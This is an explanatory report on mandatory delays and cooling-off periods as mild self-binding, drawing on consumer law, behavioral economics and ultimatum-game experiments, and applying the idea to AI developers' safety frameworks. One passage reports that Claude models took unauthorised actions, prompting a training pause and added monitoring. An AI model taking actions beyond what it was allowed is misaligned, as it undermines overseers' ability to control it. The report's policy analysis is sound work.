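# Cooling-off periods and mandatory delays as a mild form of self-binding

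## What a mandatory delay is and how it differs from a ban

A mandatory delay requires a minimum time to pass before a decision takes final effect. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) lists gun purchases, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption as acts for which some governments require a wait. Many countries also let consumers back out of certain contracts within a few days of signing, a time usually called a cooling-off period. Unlike a ban, which applies however long someone has thought about their decision, a mandatory delay lets them go ahead once the time is up.

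Suppose a door-to-door salesperson persuades a homeowner to buy a new roof on a Monday. Under the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Cooling-Off Rule, the owner has until midnight on Thursday to cancel for a full refund, without giving a reason. If the owner does nothing, the sale stands. At the time of the sale, the seller must tell the owner about the right to cancel and provide two copies of a cancellation form. To cancel, the owner signs one copy and mails it before the deadline. The seller then has ten days to return the money.

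The Canadian province of Ontario went further with some goods. *Door-to-door sales ban takes effect in Ontario* (Global News, 2018) reports that a law restricting doorstep sales of furnaces, water heaters and air conditioners took effect on 1 March 2018. According to the Government of Ontario's *Door-to-door sales and home service contracts*, companies may not offer or sell these products at a home unless the householder contacted them first to arrange a purchase. If a salesperson sells a furnace at the door anyway, the contract is void and the householder may keep the furnace without paying for it. A householder who still wants the deal after thinking about it for a week has no valid contract and would have to call the company and start again.

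Ontario kept the delay when it brought in the ban. Householders still have ten days to cancel other contracts worth more than $50 that they sign at home, and ten days for a furnace too if they invited the seller. Grossmann also found people adding one rule to another in an experiment with a representative sample of Americans. Each participant made rules for a stranger who could open up to 25 boxes. Every box held $20, but one also hid a "curveball" that wiped out all the winnings. All the rule-makers could cap the number of boxes, and some could also make the player wait a day before choosing. Those who could impose a wait set the same caps, on average, as those who could not, and the people who did impose one were no more lenient than the rest. They added the wait as an extra restriction rather than loosening the cap in exchange. The wait added little inconvenience in this game, since the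 player had to take part on both days anyway, so people might be more willing to trade one rule for the other where waiting is a greater burden. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a delay will replace a ban just because it is milder.

Grossmann points out that a delay also burdens everyone who wants to act, including people who have already thought the matter through.

### Hot states and self-binding

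The usual argument for making people wait is that a temporary "hot" state, such as anger, desire, fear or the pressure to launch a product, distorts their judgment. Psychologists contrast this with a neutral, or "cold", state. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, a study of 98 smokers, the hot state is craving a cigarette. Earlier research had found that people in a cold state often underestimate how strongly a hot state will affect them. This is one form of projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future wishes will resemble one's present ones. The bias also affects people in a hot state, so someone in a rage may plan as if the rage were permanent.

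A salesperson in the home can produce a mild hot state. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) records that, when the agency reviewed the rule, several people commented that some householders sign only to get the seller out of the house. An hour later that pressure is gone, but the householder is still bound by the contract unless the law provides a way out.

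People who see a hot state coming can also prepare for it themselves. Self-binding means limiting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly. The standard example is Ulysses, who in Homer's *Odyssey* has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he begs for release while the song lasts.

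Tying oneself to a mast removes an option entirely. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, also describes milder methods, in which people make an option more costly or available only after a delay. Both are soft self-binding, which slows or burdens a later choice without removing it. Ulysses could have told his crew to untie him if he was still asking an hour after he first asked. That order would also have saved him, as long as the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens within the hour. It would have let him take command again if he had a good reason to, such as a storm, whereas the order he actually gave would have kept him at the mast.

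Economists use "soft" a little differently from this report. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, call a commitment soft when breaking it has few consequences beyond a bad conscience. Their example is a savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". A long wait can be a much greater burden than that, but it still counts as soft here because the person can still make the choice afterwards.

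Bryan and colleagues also show the risk of hard commitments. They imagine a runner, Rachel, who promises a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. The promise helps her only if she was right at the start about what the run was worth to her, and during the run she may well know more about how much it hurts. A hard commitment favors her earlier judgment over her later one whatever happens in between. A delay assumes only that a wish which disappears within the set time was not worth acting on. If the wish is still there at the end, the person can act on it.

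### Before the act or after it

Mandatory delays come in two forms. A waiting period is a delay before the act. In a state with a waiting period for guns, for example, a buyer pays and comes back some days later for the weapon. A withdrawal window, like the one the American roof buyer has, is a period after the act during which the person can cancel the deal without giving a reason.

The two forms differ most in what happens when a person does nothing. A gun buyer who loses interest, forgets or cannot face the trip ends up without a gun, while a roof buyer who forgets or cannot face the paperwork still gets the roof, even if the two periods are equally long. Doing nothing is common. In a survey of American businesses, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), sellers reported that few customers ever cancel.

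A delay can combine a waiting period with a withdrawal window. In one version of Grossmann's game, the player chose on the first day and could revise the choice on the second, and the boxes stayed shut until then. The act had to wait, as in a waiting period, but if the player did nothing, the first choice was carried out, as in a withdrawal window. A similar problem arises in European consumer law. Mankowski (2012), in *Right of Withdrawal*, argued that a doorstep sale should have no effect while the buyer can still withdraw, because otherwise the seller could demand payment in the meantime. A mail-order sale has to take effect at once, since the buyer needs the goods in hand to inspect them. In both cases, the contract becomes final if the buyer does nothing. Anyone drafting a delay therefore has to decide both when the act may begin and what happens if the person does nothing.

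A withdrawal window also works only for acts that can be undone, such as a sale, where the seller can refund the money and collect the goods. Nobody can undo a gunshot, and a company that has published an AI model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so acts like these need a waiting period instead.

Most mandatory delays have exceptions. A waiver is an exception that shortens or skips the delay, usually because of an emergency. The FTC's rule, for example, does not cover a sale that the buyer needs to meet an emergency. It matters a lot who can grant a waiver, because a delay that people can waive while they are in the hot state will fail most often when they need it most. The trade association for direct sellers asked the FTC to let companies replace the three-day right to cancel with their own return policies, which it said were often more generous. The FTC refused, reasoning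 that without a fixed minimum, the right to cancel would become something to haggle over during a high-pressure sale.

### Who imposes the delay, what ends it and what it is for

Strictly speaking, the FTC's rule binds buyers and sellers, not the lawmakers who made it. A delay is self-binding in the full sense when people set it for their own future conduct, but Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, thought people rarely do this against their own passions, perhaps because they lack the means.

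A body that makes a rule for itself falls between the two. A parliament may require some days between two votes on a bill, for example, or a company may require a pause before a launch. The members who wrote the rule may have left by the time it matters. Current members who are in a hurry can often repeal it by the same vote that passed it, and the delay then binds them only as much as the repeal procedure does. A body's motives are also harder to judge than a person's. Bryan and colleagues do not count an arrangement as a commitment device if its purpose is to influence other people, and a company that announces a pause may be hoping to impress regulators or persuade its rivals to pause too.

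Some delays end on a date and others when somebody has met a condition. A delay of three business days ends on schedule whether or not the buyer has calmed down or looked at other quotes. A delay can also combine the two, with a fixed minimum that a condition can extend. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left room for a longer delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A delay that ends only on a condition may never end, and it works like a ban until somebody meets the condition. Somebody also has to judge whether the condition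 has been met, and that may be the person who is waiting.

Besides letting a hot state pass, a delay can give people time to find things out or get work done. Mankowski's mail-order buyer uses the time to inspect the goods, and a borrower can use it to read a long credit agreement. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some of its training earlier in 2026 after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions. The company told reporters that it needed the time to install live monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it runs the models.

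A delay can also give others warning. When a union has to give notice of a strike, the employer has time to negotiate and the public has time to make other plans. Other delays are meant simply to slow a process down. A deployment lag, for example, is a required minimum time between training a model and using it for a stated purpose, such as AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day lag as an experiment. Amodei called this "a first small step towards a speed limit" in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

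Which of these purposes a delay serves determines how long it should be and how to tell whether it worked. Three days may be plenty for a buyer to get over a sales pitch but far too little for engineers to test a model. A delay meant for reflection achieves nothing if nobody reconsiders, whereas a speed limit still does its job.

Many governments also use "cooling-off period" for the time former ministers and officials must wait before they take jobs in industries they used to oversee. These rules are meant to prevent conflicts of interest and the sale of inside contacts. They do not protect anyone from a hasty decision, so they are not mandatory delays in the sense used here.

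### Why the question arises for AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what must be in place before they proceed. A framework usually contains release criteria, the conditions a model must meet before the company releases it or uses it internally. An override is a decision to proceed when a criterion is unmet, or to loosen the criterion so that it counts as met. Without a law, the same company writes the criteria, judges whether its model meets them and can rewrite them, all while competitors launch their own models. Testing time is often short. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *We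 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

A mandatory delay before an override would hold a model back until a set time had passed. Some frameworks already contain time limits, but these can be deadlines rather than delays. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework called for a published discussion of risks within 30 days of certain internal deployments, while the model was already in use, according to *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post which argues that the company missed that deadline for one of its models. A developer could also forbid itself overrides altogether, as Ulysses did, but it would then be stuck if one of its criteria turned out to be badly drawn. With a delay, it could correct the mistake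 after the wait, but a management determined to launch an unsafe model could also go ahead then.

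## Why waiting should help, and when it should not

A mandatory delay can stop a bad decision only if something changes while the person waits. Usually that is a feeling, but it can also be how near the reward is or what the person knows. The perfectly consistent planner of textbook economics ranks the options the same way after a wait unless the wait brings new information, a standard result set out in the lecture slides *Procrastination Talk* (2014). If such a person wants a gun on Monday, they still want it on Thursday, and the delay has only made them take a second trip.

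### Feelings that fade

In the 1990s the economist George Loewenstein wrote about the "empathy gap" that makes it hard for people in a cold state to predict how they will feel in a hot one, or the reverse. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes heroin addicts at a clinic who chose between extra cash and an extra dose of a heroin substitute, either of which they would get five days later. Those who chose just before receiving that day's dose valued the extra dose almost twice as much as those who chose just after.

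The same paper turns this kind of error into a formula. Let u(c, s) be the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c when in state s. A person who is now in state s′ predicts that satisfaction as

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′)

The number α measures projection bias on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, people predict their future tastes correctly, and at 1, they expect to feel exactly as they do now. In between, they see which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which office workers chose a snack to eat a week later. Among workers who were hungry and expected to be hungry again, 78% chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who were full and expected to be full again. Among those who were hungry but expected to be full, 42% did, which means they had allowed for about two-thirds of the change.

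Projection bias matters most for purchases that last. Suppose an exercise bike costs $120, lasts 100 days and gives its owner an average of $1 of enjoyment a day, so that it costs $20 more than it is worth. On a day of unusual enthusiasm, when a day's use feels worth $2, a shopper with an α of 0.4 values each future day at $1.40 and the bike at $140, and buys it. On a gloomy day, the same bias would make them turn down a good bike. The two errors do not cancel out, because someone who wrongly declines can come back tomorrow, while someone who wrongly buys is usually stuck. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that, given enough chances to buy, a person with projection bias buys everything they should and some things they should not.

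A delay works against this by requiring the shopper to be enthusiastic twice. Suppose the shopper is enthusiastic enough to buy the bike on one day in ten, and each day's mood is independent of the last. Over a month, the chance of buying is 96%. If the shop sells only to people who ask for the bike and still want it three days later, the chance drops to about 22%. But the shopper can ask again whenever the mood returns, so a short delay mostly postpones the mistake, and over a year the chance climbs back to 96%.

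Loewenstein and colleagues also expect cooling-off laws to change how sellers behave. Because of projection bias, sellers profit from hype, mood music and one-click ordering, which help close the sale before buyers' excitement passes. If buyers can return the goods once they have calmed down, and returns are expensive for sellers, then sellers profit more from selling to people in an ordinary mood. A withdrawal window could therefore help buyers even if hardly anyone used it.

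### Rewards that come at once

People can also choose badly without any strong feeling, simply because one of the options pays off now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, almost everyone would pick the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most people put the job off. This is present bias, and economists usually write it as

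U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's satisfaction, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the satisfactions of later days. The factor δ discounts each further day a little, as an ordinary interest rate would. The factor β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, further discounts everything after today. Suppose β = 0.8 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. In February both dates lie in the future, so seven hours of work on 1 April count as 5.6 and eight hours on the later date count as 6.4, and the person prefers the earlier date. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so the person prefers to wait.

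A temptation that gives 10 units of pleasure immediately and 12 units of harm later looks worthwhile on the spot, since 10 − 0.8 × 12 = 0.4. If the person has to apply for it a week ahead, they discount the pleasure and the harm equally, the sum is 0.8 × (10 − 12) = −1.6, and they do not apply. The delay removes the bias without changing the reward itself. Even pigeons show something like this. In *Picoeconomics* (1992), Ainslie describes birds that took an immediate reward whenever they could, though some of them blocked it when given the chance a few seconds earlier.

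Whether the wait corrects present bias depends on when the choice becomes final. If the person can apply at no cost and decide again at the end of the week, the pleasure is immediate again and the sum returns to 0.4. The records of a waiting period should therefore differ depending on whether feelings fade or present bias is the problem. If feelings fade, many people should apply and not come back, whereas if the problem is present bias, fewer people should apply and most of those who do should go through with it.

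Withdrawal windows are less effective. They leave the reward at the moment of signing and make cancelling a small chore today in return for money later, which present-biased people tend to put off. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that projection bias may explain why people join a gym they later stop using, but that naive hopes about their own self-control better explain why they are slow to cancel. A short deadline might even work better than a long one here, because on the last day people can no longer put off cancelling until tomorrow.

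Which bias matters more depends on the decision. Loewenstein and colleagues think present bias explains why people overeat potato chips, since each bag is a small, immediate pleasure. They think projection bias is more likely to explain mistakes in buying a car or getting married, since most of the consequences lie in the future.

People who know their own weakness could in principle commit themselves in advance, but they would give up flexibility by doing so. Laibson (2015) modelled a person who can either commit to doing a task at a set time or stay free to pick a convenient moment later. Committing was the better choice only within a limited range of conditions. At one edge of that range, where the person would have done the task promptly anyway, even a tiny fee put them off committing. This may partly explain why delays so often come from lawmakers rather than from the people the delays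 protect.

### Elster on delay as precommitment

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster described binding oneself as making one decision now to make another more likely later. He added that the method must work through something in the outside world, because a private resolution tends to give way under the same pressure as the original intention. A delay can meet that condition if someone else enforces it, unlike a promise to oneself to sleep on it.

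In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, the opening of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. The reasons in *Ulysses Revisited* are passion, a change of preferences and inconsistency over time. Delay suits passion, which Elster later described as having a "short half-life", so almost any obstacle to acting at once might be enough. Delay can also help with inconsistency over time if it puts time between the choice and the reward. It does not help with a lasting change of preferences. A young radical who fears becoming a conservative at fifty gains nothing from a week's wait, since the fifty-year-old would be just as conservative a week later.

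Loewenstein and colleagues are more hopeful than Elster that people will impose delays on themselves, and point to folk rules such as counting to ten before answering or never buying a car on the first visit. These rules show that people know about the problem, but most are promises to oneself that nobody else enforces, so they are weak evidence that people will accept a delay they cannot break.

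In 1979 Elster was enthusiastic about constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but he later wrote that he had "recanted" in *Ulysses Unbound*. He credited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. When any body adopts a delay, the people who vote for it may be thinking less of their own lapses in judgment than of what their opponents or successors will want to do.

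### Who pays for the wait

In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argued for "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that greatly help people who would otherwise make a mistake and place little or no burden on everyone else. They meant this as a test that both supporters and opponents of regulation could use, and applied it to retirement saving, consumer protection and family law. A three-day wait for a marriage licence is a good candidate, because it barely troubles a couple who have been engaged for a year and may protect a couple who have just met. A ban rarely passes this test, because people with good reasons to act lose the whole value of the act. But even a light delay can fail if few people were about to make a mistake or if waiting does not change their minds.

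Eidenmüller (2011), in *Why Withdrawal Rights?*, is stricter and would grant a right to withdraw only where the benefits clearly outweigh the costs. He points out that sellers in a competitive market pass the cost of cancelled contracts on in their prices, so all buyers pay for the right whether they want it or not. He finds three grounds on which the benefits might still justify it.

Waiting can help when buyers lack information. Someone who orders a coat online cannot tell whether it fits until the parcel arrives, and then finds out within minutes. But waiting provides this information only for goods that reveal their quality in use. A client often cannot judge a lawyer's advice even afterwards, so a fortnight to reconsider helps little. Eidenmüller sees no reason to make the right to withdraw mandatory for online purchases, since the shopper is calm. Instead, he argues, sellers should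 have to offer a choice at the checkout between a contract with that right and a slightly cheaper one without it.

Outside pressure, such as from a salesperson in the living room or on a sales excursion that buyers cannot easily leave, distorts the decision to buy. It would also distort a decision about whether to have a right to withdraw, so in these cases the right has to be mandatory. The FTC reasoned similarly when it refused to let door-to-door sellers substitute their own return policies.

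The remaining ground for a delay is distortion in the buyer's own judgment, such as excessive optimism or present bias. European law grants withdrawal rights for timeshares, consumer loans and life insurance, and Eidenmüller accepts them with some reluctance. He notes that a buyer who cannot follow a complicated loan agreement on the day of signing will probably not follow it any better during the cooling-off period. He still accepts these rights because the contracts can ruin people, sales staff often add pressure, and the buyer can use the time to ask someone for advice. The last two reasons again concern pressure and missing information, and the delay alone does very little for a person whose optimism is permanent.

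He accepts a right to withdraw based on distorted judgment only if the distortion normally disappears within the cooling-off period. He also warns that if people could withdraw from every contract, they would have less reason to think before signing and would lose the chance to learn from small mistakes. He would not extend the right to businesses, except as an option in distance selling, because they know more than consumers and have experience of sales tactics and time pressure. That argument addresses pressure from a seller, but not pressure that builds up inside a firm because of its own deadlines or its rivals.

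### How long a wait has to be

Eidenmüller's condition can be made exact with a simple model. Suppose an act is truly worth u to a person, but in a hot state it seems to be worth

u + h·e^(−λt)

where h is the extra pull of the feeling at the start, t is the time since then, and λ is the rate at which the pull fades. For a bad act, u is negative. The person drops the idea once the pull has become smaller than the harm, which happens when the wait T satisfies

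T > (1/λ)·ln(h/|u|)

For example, an employee who is furious with a manager might want to resign, even though resigning would leave them 2 units worse off. Anger initially adds 8 units to the appeal of resigning and has a half-life of one day, so λ is about 0.69. After one day it adds 4 units, and after two days it adds 2, which exactly offsets the harm. After any longer wait, the employee stays. Someone with a good reason to resign, for whom u is positive, still wants to leave after the two days and has lost only that time.

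How fast the feeling fades matters more than how strong it is. Doubling the anger to 16 adds one day to the necessary wait, while doubling the half-life doubles the wait. If the feeling doesn't fade at all (λ = 0), no wait is long enough. A pressure that renews itself daily, such as a rival's progress or an unpaid debt, comes close to this. The formula also implies that, for a given pull, delays prevent the worst mistakes soonest. A one-day wait is enough to prevent a mistake that does 4 units of harm, but preventing one that does only half a unit takes four days.

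For a withdrawal window, the sum also has to include the effort of cancelling and any attachment to the purchase. If the paperwork takes 1 unit of effort and owning the thing makes it feel worth 1.5 units more than before, the buyer cancels only if the deal is worse than −2.5. The buyer would keep a deal worth −2 however long the window stayed open.

### Discretion, a delay and a ban compared

Whether a delay is better than a ban depends on how many mistakes the delay prevents and how bad they are. In an invented example, an organisation's members ask 100 times to break one of its rules. In 70 cases, breaking the rule would be right and worth 4 units. In the other 30, it would be a mistake that does 10 units of harm. Discretion lets everyone who asks go ahead at once, a ban lets nobody, and a delay lets everyone go ahead after a wait, which takes 1 unit off the value of each good request.

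| Rule | Good requests | Bad requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 70 × 4 = 280 | 30 × −10 = −300 | −20 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay that stops 20 bad requests | 70 × 3 = 210 | 10 × −10 = −100 | +110 |
| Delay that stops no bad requests | 70 × 3 = 210 | 30 × −10 = −300 | −90 |

A delay that changes nobody's mind is the worst of the four options, because it makes people wait without preventing any mistakes. A delay is better than discretion only if it prevents more than 7 of the 30 mistakes, and better than the ban only if it prevents more than 9.

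If each mistake costs 100, the ban is much better than the delay. A delay that stops 20 of the 30 mistakes now scores 210 − 1,000 = −790, and it would have to stop 28 to beat the ban. If it stops only 20, it beats the ban only when a mistake costs less than 21. A delay therefore suits mistakes that are common and bearable, but where a single mistake could be a disaster, it has to stop nearly all of them to be the better rule.

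The comparison assumes that everybody obeys the ban and nobody repeals it, which makes the ban look better than it would be in practice. It also assumes that every good request loses the same small amount of value from waiting, although in an emergency the wait may destroy the whole value of acting. Finally, it leaves out anything people learn while they wait. If somebody uses the time to test a product or get a second opinion, the delay can prevent mistakes that have nothing to do with a hot state, so it works better than the decay formula implies.

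Feelings can also fluctuate rather than fade smoothly. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care whose will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, fluctuated by an average of 30% over 12 hours and by more than 60% over 30 days. With swings this large, a person's preference at the end of a wait depends partly on which day it ends. Asking the person more than once would be more informative than asking once after a longer wait.

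The most doubtful assumption is that the calm judgment is the true one. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" The answer is easy in Homer, because the Sirens kill people, but it may be harder elsewhere. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life, against 42% of people who had cancer. The healthy people were calmer, but they may have misjudged what three months would be worth to them. This is less of a problem for a delay than for a ban or an advance directive, because a delay lets the later self make the final decision. It still favours motives that last through the wait, and some good reasons for acting, such as moral outrage or well-founded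 fear, also weaken with time.

### How a delay can backfire

The decay model assumes that the pull of the feeling shrinks. But someone who spends the waiting time going over an insult may get angrier, which makes λ negative. Suppose an act of revenge has a downside of 2 units and a pull of 1.5 on Monday. It is unattractive then, but if brooding has doubled the pull to 3 by Wednesday, it is attractive, and the delay has ended at the wrong time. On this view, what people do while they wait matters, and the riskiest delay is one that leaves them alone with the grievance.

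Seneca seems to contradict himself on whether delay is a good remedy for anger. In one passage, which an old Utah newspaper reprinted as *Remedy for Anger*, he calls delay the greatest remedy because it gives an angry person time to judge correctly. In another, from *Of Anger*, he calls it "a tardy remedy for a hasty disorder" and would use it only when everything else has failed. Other passions can wait for treatment, he argues, but anger "reaches its full height as soon as it begins". The two passages are compatible if the difficulty is starting the delay in time. A waiting period at a gun shop can delay an angry person who has no gun, but it comes too late for one who already has a gun at home.

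Attachment to goods makes withdrawal windows in particular less effective. In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. This is the endowment effect, in which owning a thing makes it seem more valuable. The would-be buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39, so they underestimated how attached they would become. Loewenstein and colleagues infer that shoppers buy in the mistaken belief that they can always return things, and that this makes money-back guarantees cheaper for shops to offer. A right to cancel could therefore lead to more bad purchases if it persuades hesitant people to buy and they then keep the goods.

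Eidenmüller adds that people play down evidence that they chose badly, which also keeps them from cancelling. He considered reversing the rule, so that a contract would lapse unless the buyer confirmed it at the end of the period. That would deal with forgetting and procrastination too, since doing nothing would end the deal. He rejected it because most buyers would confirm, so the extra step would be wasted on them, and because others would order things for temporary use and let the contract lapse. Retailers already report customers who buy wedding dresses and evening wear, wear them once and send them back. His objections are weaker when decisions are rare and important and there is nothing to borrow, as with a vote to suspend a rule, because one extra confirmation then takes little effort.

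Finally, people may hurry to act before a delay begins. Traders who expect an exchange to halt trading have a reason to sell first, and buyers have a reason to buy this month if a waiting period becomes law next month. A permanent delay that starts with each request is harder to avoid, but people can still prepare for it. Someone who files a request every month just in case will always have one whose waiting time is nearly over, so they can act with little delay when the hot state arrives.

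## Experiments on making people wait

In an experiment, the researchers decide who has to wait. If the people who waited choose differently from those who did not, the likely cause is the wait rather than a difference between cautious and hasty people. Researchers can also learn why waiting works by varying what people know during the wait. The drawback is that the decisions are usually small, such as whether to accept two euros.

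### Anger over an unfair offer

Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as €10 with a stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested share; if not, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take a single euro, but people often refuse offers that low. Brain scans link these refusals to activity in regions associated with disgust and anger, so researchers can use the game to produce a hot state easily.

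Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University play the game in pairs. In half the pairs, the responder answered as soon as the offer appeared, and both players then filled in a questionnaire. In the other half, the responder filled in the questionnaire between seeing the offer and answering it, a wait of about ten minutes. The wait raised acceptance of €1 from zero to 66% and acceptance of €2 from 16% to 75%. It made no significant difference to acceptance of higher offers. The content of the questionnaire, which covered favourite colours, puzzles or opinions on social justice, did not seem to matter.

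These effects are very large for a ten-minute delay, but each group had only 42 responders and only some of them received a low offer, so the percentages are based on few people.

The proposers also knew about the wait, and they offered slightly less when there was one. With the wait, a proposer who offered €1 earned about €6 on average (66% of €9), whereas one who offered an even split could earn at most €5. Without the wait, a proposer who offered €1 earned nothing. Responders' anger therefore also protects them, and a delay that the other side knows about can lead to worse offers.

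*Emotions, rejections, and cooling off in the ultimatum game* (Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg, 2001), an earlier test of the same game, reportedly found that an hour's wait changed little. If both results are right, the length of the wait cannot explain the difference, since the longer wait had less effect.

Waiting a day also had a modest effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a simpler version of the game online with 1,250 people, mostly students. The proposer could offer only an even split or an 8:2 split. Responders answered at once and then learned, to their surprise, that they would get an email 24 hours later letting them change their answer. Some pairs played for cash and others for tickets in a lottery with six prizes of €500. The lottery was meant to imitate high stakes, although each ticket was worth only €1 on average.

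Of the 94 cash players who received the 8:2 offer, 40 refused it in their first answer and 37 in their final answer a day later. Among the 112 lottery players who received it, refusals fell from 31 to 23. Oechssler and his co-authors conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high, but the evidence is thin. In the lottery group, 11 people switched from refusing to accepting and three switched the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in that direction about 3% of the time, and in either direction about 6% of the time. In the cash group, nine people switched to accepting and six to refusing. Of those who first refused, 35% switched in the lottery group and 23% in the cash group, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people.

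The experiment also had no group that answered twice without a wait, so some people may have changed their minds simply because somebody asked them again.

A day may have had less effect than ten minutes for at least two reasons. First, the Maastricht students who did not wait were unusually likely to refuse. Among those offered €2, 84% turned it down, about twice the rate in the German cash game, so refusals had much more room to fall. Second, the two experiments tested different kinds of delay. Grimm and Mengel used a waiting period, in which responders waited before giving any answer. The German responders had something closer to a withdrawal window, because their first answer stood unless they changed it. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike reversing themselves and that this could have hidden part of the effect.

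Their questionnaire results also suggest that anger had not disappeared after a day. Responders with the 8:2 offer reported more anger and envy when making their final decision than those with an even split, and the cash and lottery players reported similar levels. Of the 11 lottery players who relented, nine said, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. They may still have been angry but had time to decide that rejecting the offer was not worth losing the tickets.

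Waiting can also make some people less forgiving. Galeotti (2013), in *An Experiment on Waiting Time and Punishing Behavior*, used a game in which one player can take part of another's money, and the victim can destroy money to stop the taker from getting it. Waiting made victims less likely to destroy money overall, but after a longer wait they destroyed it more often when the taker had taken a lot. This would fit with petty grievances fading while people brood over serious ones, although the experiment did not test brooding directly.

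The longest wait in these studies of resentment was several weeks. In *Reciprocity Under Brief and Long‐Time Delays*, Gagnon and Noussair (2020) ran three experiments in which workers learned their wage and then chose how hard to work, either within a few hours or several weeks later. Workers usually work harder when they are paid well than when they are paid badly, but this link was weaker after several weeks, apparently because of the workers on low pay. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Reciprocity Persist Over Time?* (2017), reports that average effort was about the same after both delays. It also describes both choices as "cold", since even the workers who chose on the same day had had some time to calm down. The experiments therefore suggest that attitudes can keep changing long after the initial anger.

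Time to reflect made no difference in dictator games or cheating games, according to a 2018 paper by Andersen, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Marx, cited in *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016, revised 2021). In a dictator game, one player decides alone how much money to give to another, and in a cheating game, players can lie to earn more. Neither game starts with an insult, so the players may have had little to cool off from.

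### Less work now or more work later

Waiting might also help people who put too much weight on what is pleasant now. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova tested this by paying 122 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, $20 each for a session of about three hours. Participants counted the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, a boring task that took roughly a minute per table. They divided the tables between two working hours, and putting work off usually meant doing more in total. At the steepest rate, they could do 40 tables in the first hour, 60 in the second, or a mixture. Participants couldn't leave early by working fast, so they were choosing only when to have free time and how much.

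The researchers compared four groups in order to separate a wait before the choice from a wait before the work.

| Group | Learned the options | Chose | Began the first working hour | Average tables in that hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | At the start | At the start | At the start | 30.4 |
| Wait before choosing | At the start | After one hour | After one hour | 35.4 |
| Choice in advance | At the start | At the start | After one hour | 31.6 |
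| Wait without knowing the options | After one hour | After one hour | After one hour | 29.1 |

People who knew the options and waited an hour before choosing scheduled five more tables for the first working hour than people who chose at once. They scheduled all the work for that hour in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for people who chose at once. Choosing an hour before the work began added only about one table.

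This does not fit well with the theory of present bias, which predicts that choosing in advance should help and that a wait should do nothing if people decide at the end of it. In this experiment, the wait helped more than choosing in advance did. Imas and his co-authors found some present bias, with an estimated β of 0.91, where 1 would mean none. But having no time to think had a larger effect in their model, equivalent to a further discount factor of 0.84 on what came later.

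Their preferred explanation is that people need time to imagine how a later event will feel. When they first hear about the job, they have a clear idea of the tedium about to start but only a vague one of the extra tedium in the second hour. An hour's thought makes the later part clearer. The group that spent an idle hour without knowing the options supports this explanation, since they chose much as people who had not waited did. This matters for when a waiting period should begin, because a homeowner who waits three days before seeing the roofer's price has had no time to think about it.

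The wait also had a smaller and statistically insignificant effect when putting work off did not increase the total amount of work. This suggests that the waiting group was choosing better, not just coming to prefer early work. The evidence is weak, though, because the effect in that case did not differ significantly from the effect in the others.

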